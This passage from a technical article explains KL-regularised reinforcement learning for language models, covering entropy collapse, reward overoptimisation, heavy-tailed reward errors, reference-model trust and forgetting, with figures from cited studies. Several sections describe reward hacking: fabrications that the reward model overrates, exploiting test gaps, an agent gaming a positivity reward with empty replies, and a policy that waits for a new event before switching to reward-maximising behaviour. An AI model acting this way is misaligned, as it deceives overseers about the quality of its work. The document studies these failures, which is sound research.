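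| Steps | Effective temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.569, 0.315, 0.116 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0000, 0.0001, 0.9999 | 0.001 |

No single step moves the policy by more than about 0.003 nats, yet after 100 steps it is almost deterministic.

Adding a fixed reference with coefficient β stops the temperature from falling below β, but a small β takes many steps to have a noticeable effect. With η = 10 and β = 0.001, the effective temperature after 250 steps is 0.0405, compared with 0.0400 without the reference (β = 0).

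Real updates are noisy and incomplete, and PPO and GRPO limit steps by clipping probability ratios instead of penalising KL, so the formula gives only the general tendency. It applies more directly when developers periodically replace the reference model, as *DeepSeek-R1* reports doing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same rule for such resets and tests them against using a lower β. The two methods had matching reward model scores, as the formula predicts, but the resets achieved a significantly higher true reward. Procedures with the same limiting distribution can therefore produce different models, because the policy changes differently during optimisation.

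### What happens to entropy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the decline in randomness by tracking the average entropy of the next token. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with β = 0 by default. Entropy fell sharply at first and then kept falling towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. After 800 steps, both figures were above 93%.

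In all their runs without an intervention, a simple formula related accuracy R to entropy H:

R = b − a exp(H)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. exp(H) is the effective number of equally likely next tokens, so accuracy rises linearly as this number falls towards 1. At 1, the entropy is zero and accuracy is at its ceiling, b − a. Cui and colleagues suggest using the early part of a run to predict this ceiling.

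They attribute the decline in entropy to the covariance between how likely a token is and how much the update changes its score. In a softmax policy, entropy falls when the update raises the scores of tokens that are already likely, and rises when it favours unlikely ones. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.325 nats. If the likely token is correct and an update raises its score by 0.1 relative to the other, entropy falls to 0.306. If the unlikely token is correct and gains by the same amount, entropy rises to 0.345. Trained models are usually right when they are confident, so the first case dominates. In the three-response table, entropy rises while the best response is still rare and falls once it is common.

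The formula alone doesn't prove that lost entropy holds accuracy back, because a model that learns the right answers will naturally become more certain. Interventions are better evidence. Cui and colleagues found the standard entropy bonus ineffective, so they targeted the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises their departure from the previous policy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the method, gives these averages over seven mathematics tests, in per cent:

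| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it stayed more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The larger model gained most on the two hardest tests, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, where its scores rose by about 15 points. Each competition has only 30 problems, so a gain of that size means four or five more correct answers.

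Clip-Higher, which comes from DAPO, lets an update raise a token's probability by more than it can lower it. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) finds that this prevents the collapse in entropy but not a later stall in accuracy. It also warns that entropy can rise so far that noise overwhelms the learning signal.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy is influenced by the clipping threshold, the reuse of old samples and the diversity of the training data. It traces the decline in entropy mainly to tokens in better-than-average responses. It also finds that models whose entropy collapses more severely are worse calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time it had stopped exploring.

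A positive β doesn't necessarily prevent the loss. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) trained a theorem-proving model using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.02. The model became much better at finding a proof within a few attempts, but with many attempts it did worse than before training.

### Planning with and without a penalty

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied the trade-off in a setting simple enough for proofs. A model writes a path between two points in a network, one node at a time, and earns a reward of 1 if the path is valid. They prove that without a KL penalty, once the model stops making mistakes, the expected distance between its next-node probabilities and an even spread over the valid next nodes never shrinks from one update to the next.

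The cause is random drift. When every path has a reward of 1, the average update is zero, but each individual update still raises the probability of whichever path the model sampled. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it makes no update when all the sampled paths are correct. The theorem therefore doesn't explain any further loss of diversity in GRPO after it reaches perfect accuracy, although GRPO can lose diversity before then.

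With a penalty of weight λ on each token, training can settle only where the probability of each next node k is zero or proportional to

π_base(k) exp(p(k)/λ)

where π_base is the model before reinforcement learning and p(k) is the chance that the current model completes a valid path after choosing k. A penalty on the whole response would replace p(k) with the soft value, as in the shared-word example. The penalty stops a valid but rare node from disappearing, but it also limits how common that node can become. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why the literature disagrees about KL penalties. They help when the base model is already good and hold it back when it is weak.

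They tested this with a one-layer transformer on a network of 100 nodes. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but eventually gave only one path for each, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as its paths became less varied. Stronger penalties preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy. Q-learning with a reward for each step avoided this trade-off because it gives all valid next nodes the same score, but it failed almost completely when only the finished path was rewarded.

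## When the reward is wrong

Reward models make mistakes, and automatic checks sometimes pass wrong answers. If the measured reward is the true reward r(y) plus an error e(y), the target of KL-regularised training becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) exp(e(y) / β)

An error of e in a response's reward multiplies that response's weight by exp(e/β). The weight of an overrated response therefore grows exponentially with the error, and only a low probability under the reference model can offset this.

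The three responses have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and true rewards 0, 1 and 2. We add a fourth, a confident fabrication with a true reward of 0 that the reward model scores at 5. Its reference probability is 0.001, which lowers the first response's probability to 0.599. The table gives the exact target distribution at several values of β.

| β | Probability of the fabrication | Measured reward | True reward | KL to reference |
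|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.727 | 4.07 | 0.43 | 4.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 5.00 | 0.001 | 6.90 |

As β falls, the measured reward keeps rising, but the true reward rises and then collapses. Better optimisation cannot help, because every row describes a perfectly trained model. At β = 0.25, a model whose training stopped well short of the target would be more useful than one that reached it.

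### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", score. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

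With d for the square root of the KL from the initial model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. It correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The proxy score kept rising, eventually in a roughly straight line against d, as Bai and colleagues had found earlier in 2022.

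A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. With different penalty weights, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. How the model moves can also matter, since resetting the reference model gave a higher true reward than lowering β. KL is also not a common scale for comparing how much different methods optimise, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain.

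Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

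σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. Beyond a KL of about ln(pM), the data cannot support any further gain. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore justifies only about 4.6 more nats.

They tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score rose almost linearly with √(ln M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, ln M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), but √M fitted much worse (R² = 0.803). The pattern persisted when noise flipped a third of the labels.

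Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n. They also reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the Boltzmann target without training. The two methods gave similar results, so the limit does not come from a flaw in reinforcement learning algorithms. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or full policy training.

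### Which errors do the damage

If the error e is independent of true quality among the reference model's responses, the target contains good and bad responses in the same proportions as it would with the true reward. The factor exp(e/β) has the same average at every level of quality, so this average cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The errors only increase the target's KL divergence from the reference model.

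Gao and colleagues show something similar for a normally distributed true reward with independent normal noise. In that case, the gold score always rises with the proxy score. In their experiments the gold score falls, so their proxies' errors must either depend on quality, as with the overrated fabrication, or have a distribution with extreme values.

Errors in a reward model can make high scores a poor guide to quality even if they average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes normally distributed errors with variance 4 on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and no errors on the rest. As the score required to keep a response rises, the average quality of the responses kept tends to zero, because mediocre responses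 with large errors are more common than excellent responses.

### Heavy tails

Suppose a reward model overrates one response by 10,000, and the reference model gives that response a probability of one in a million. Raising its probability to 0.01 and scaling down the rest costs

0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

This adds about 100 to the measured reward. The model still behaves exactly as before 99% of the time, and the penalty outweighs the gain only if β exceeds about 1,200.

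A single error of this size is only a bad reward model, but the same trade can be available without limit. Suppose the policy raises the probability of scores above t to 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average score, however large t is. The cost depends on how rare such scores are under the reference model:

| Threshold t | KL if scores above t have probability 1/t³ | KL if they have probability e⁻ᵗ |
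|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.675 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.944 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.992 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The required KL approaches 1 nat with the exponential tail and falls towards zero with the power law. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores have such a distribution, for any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average score above the target and a KL below the limit. The result applies to any language model flexible enough to produce the required distribution over responses.

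When the measured reward r̂ is heavy-tailed under the reference model, the Boltzmann target does not exist, because its partition function, the reference model's average of exp(r̂/β), is infinite at every β. The objective then has no maximum, since a policy can always gain more by moving a smaller amount of probability to outputs with a more extreme r̂. If the tail is exactly exponential, e⁻ᵗ, the partition function is finite only when β is greater than 1.

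If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL must have almost the same true reward as the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when the measured reward grows without limit but the true reward doesn't improve. Keeping only responses above a rising threshold also fails this way under slightly stronger conditions, so the problem is not specific to KL. But the theorem shows only that policies with this problem exist. Training may instead find policies with a large KL, which might be better.

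Existing reward models do not seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02, the opposite of the worked example. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but does not guarantee them.

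Bounded rewards remove the heavy-tail problem. If scores lie within a range of width B, the partition function is finite, and a policy can change its average score by at most B√(KL/2). If the overrated response scored only 10 more than the others, the move above would add 0.1 instead of 100. But clipping can introduce an error when the true reward has extreme values. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

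A bound does not correct a wrong ranking either. Suppose a model solves a programming problem properly 8% of the time and exploits a gap in the tests 2% of the time. Both kinds of answer earn a reward of 1, so at small β, 20% of answers under the target distribution exploit the gap.

### How far to trust the reference model

The penalty can exclude bad behaviour only if the reference model excludes it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the usual case, in which the reference model predicts what trusted people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has to give some probability to actions those people would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of 0.001, a policy that always takes the action has a KL of 6.9 nats from the predictor but an infinite KL from the people's own policy.

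Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours short programs. The argument has four steps:

1. For every program that predicts the demonstrators, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and then acts to maximise reward.
2. The second program is longer only by what it takes to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. Suppose this is 30 bits.
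3. The event has never happened, so no data can tell the two programs apart. The predictor therefore has to give reward-maximising behaviour a weight of about 2⁻³⁰ relative to the original.
4. A policy can wait for the event and then switch to that behaviour, at a total cost of about 30 bits, or 21 nats.

More training data barely helps. It can rule out events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring, and the complexity of the simplest new event grows extremely slowly.

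A long harmful plan can incur a smaller KL penalty than its first steps suggest, because the reference model predicts from context. After a few strange steps, it assigns more probability to further strange steps. In an experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher. The language model Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. The reward was based on how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

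With a KL budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the teacher learned to send empty replies. Most of the KL came from the first few. After those, the student also stopped talking, and further empty replies added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty replies, so the KL of the whole conversation is a better guide to the risk than the KL per token.

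The experiment confirms that a small budget can produce a lasting change to simple, unwanted behaviour. It doesn't show that current models can carry out the reward-maximising plans in the theorem, which assumes a predictor that no computer can run.

### Other regularisers

The chi-squared divergence, Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1, can penalise rare responses more heavily than the KL divergence does. It is about 100 for the move whose KL divergence was 0.082 nats. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in measured reward is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence times the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. Small chi-squared divergences are therefore safe even for some heavy-tailed errors, provided the variance is finite. With a chi-squared penalty, the ratio of target to reference probability grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. However,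 the penalty is just as large for a rare response that really is excellent.

Limiting a policy's total variation distance from the reference model (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) is worse than limiting its KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the measured reward. These can include actions to which the reference model gives zero probability, which a policy with finite KL divergence never takes.

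Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model instead. Their pessimistic model gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible predictor assigns to it. If three predictors give a destructive command probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0, the minimum excludes the command, whereas the average would still allow it. As long as one of the plausible predictors describes the demonstrators correctly, an agent that stays close to the pessimistic model also stays close to the demonstrators. The minimum probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model at scale, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on a handful of neural networks where mistakes could be catastrophic.

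Reward ensembles can also make the reward more cautious. If several reward models score each response and training uses the lowest score, one accurate model is enough to give the fabrication a low reward. If all the models learned the same mistake from the same data, the fabrication still gets a high reward. Aouad and colleagues cite work on ensembles and pessimistic adjustments as ways to reduce overoptimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who state in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

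Early stopping remains the simplest option, but to know when to stop, developers need to see when the true reward starts to fall. They can do this only if they can measure it independently of the reward model.

### Forgetting

A reward for a new task is also incomplete, because it doesn't measure the model's existing skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better, even without a KL penalty.

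"RL's Razor" proposes that forgetting depends on the forward KL from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. In a small image-classification problem, a quadratic curve in this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL and at most 58% for measures of how far the weights moved. For language models, the figure for forward KL was 71%. In the small problem, it was also possible to calculate the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and supervised training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

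This happens because reinforcement learning is on-policy, so it trains on the model's own samples and strengthens answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions, with a pass-or-fail reward, it converges to the successful policy with the smallest reverse KL from the original. Training a softmax policy with the exact gradient can stay fairly close to the original without reaching this minimum. In the earlier example with correct methods A and B, the closest successful policy has a KL of 1.14 nats, and a successful policy with the 204-to-1 odds that gradient training produced has 1.19 nats. Training on demonstrations that use only B would lead to 3.91 nats.

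Later work supports the role of on-policy data in limiting forgetting more clearly than the role of KL. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic puzzles. Supervised fine-tuning gained 25.5 points on the puzzles and lost 36.4 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 60.4 and lost nothing. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons, and the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold. Supervised training also caused little forgetting when the model regenerated the training samples at the start of each epoch.

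Other results are mixed:

- *GFT* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning moved a small mathematics model furthest in KL and caused the most forgetting.
- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics and found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew.
- *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used demonstrations from a Qwen model and found much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, which fits the idea that distant demonstrations do more harm.
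- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more prior ability despite a larger KL, which contradicts a simple KL rule.

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that KL on the new task is the wrong quantity for preventing forgetting. Performance on an old task is safe if the model's behaviour on that task's prompts stays close to what it was, by the same bound that limits the effect of a bounded reward, but the usual penalty uses only new prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, on five tasks in sequence. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

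| Training | Just after learning each task | After all five | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| Their method, CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

CPO penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. The ordinary penalty also helped here, though Luo and colleagues report that it did not consistently improve final accuracy across model sizes. Models trained with reinforcement learning still forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but far more than in the earlier studies, which mostly trained models on one task at a time.

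Models can forget even while training on a single fixed dataset. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training, either in the order the changing policy had produced them or shuffled. After training in the original order, Llama-3.2-3B could solve 71.2% of programming problems within 64 attempts, compared with 77.6% after shuffling. The answers were identical, so the difference came from their order. On-policy sampling keeps each update close to the current model, but that model drifts away from its earlier abilities. Mixing old successful answers back into reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting and helped the model keep its ability to solve more of the problems.
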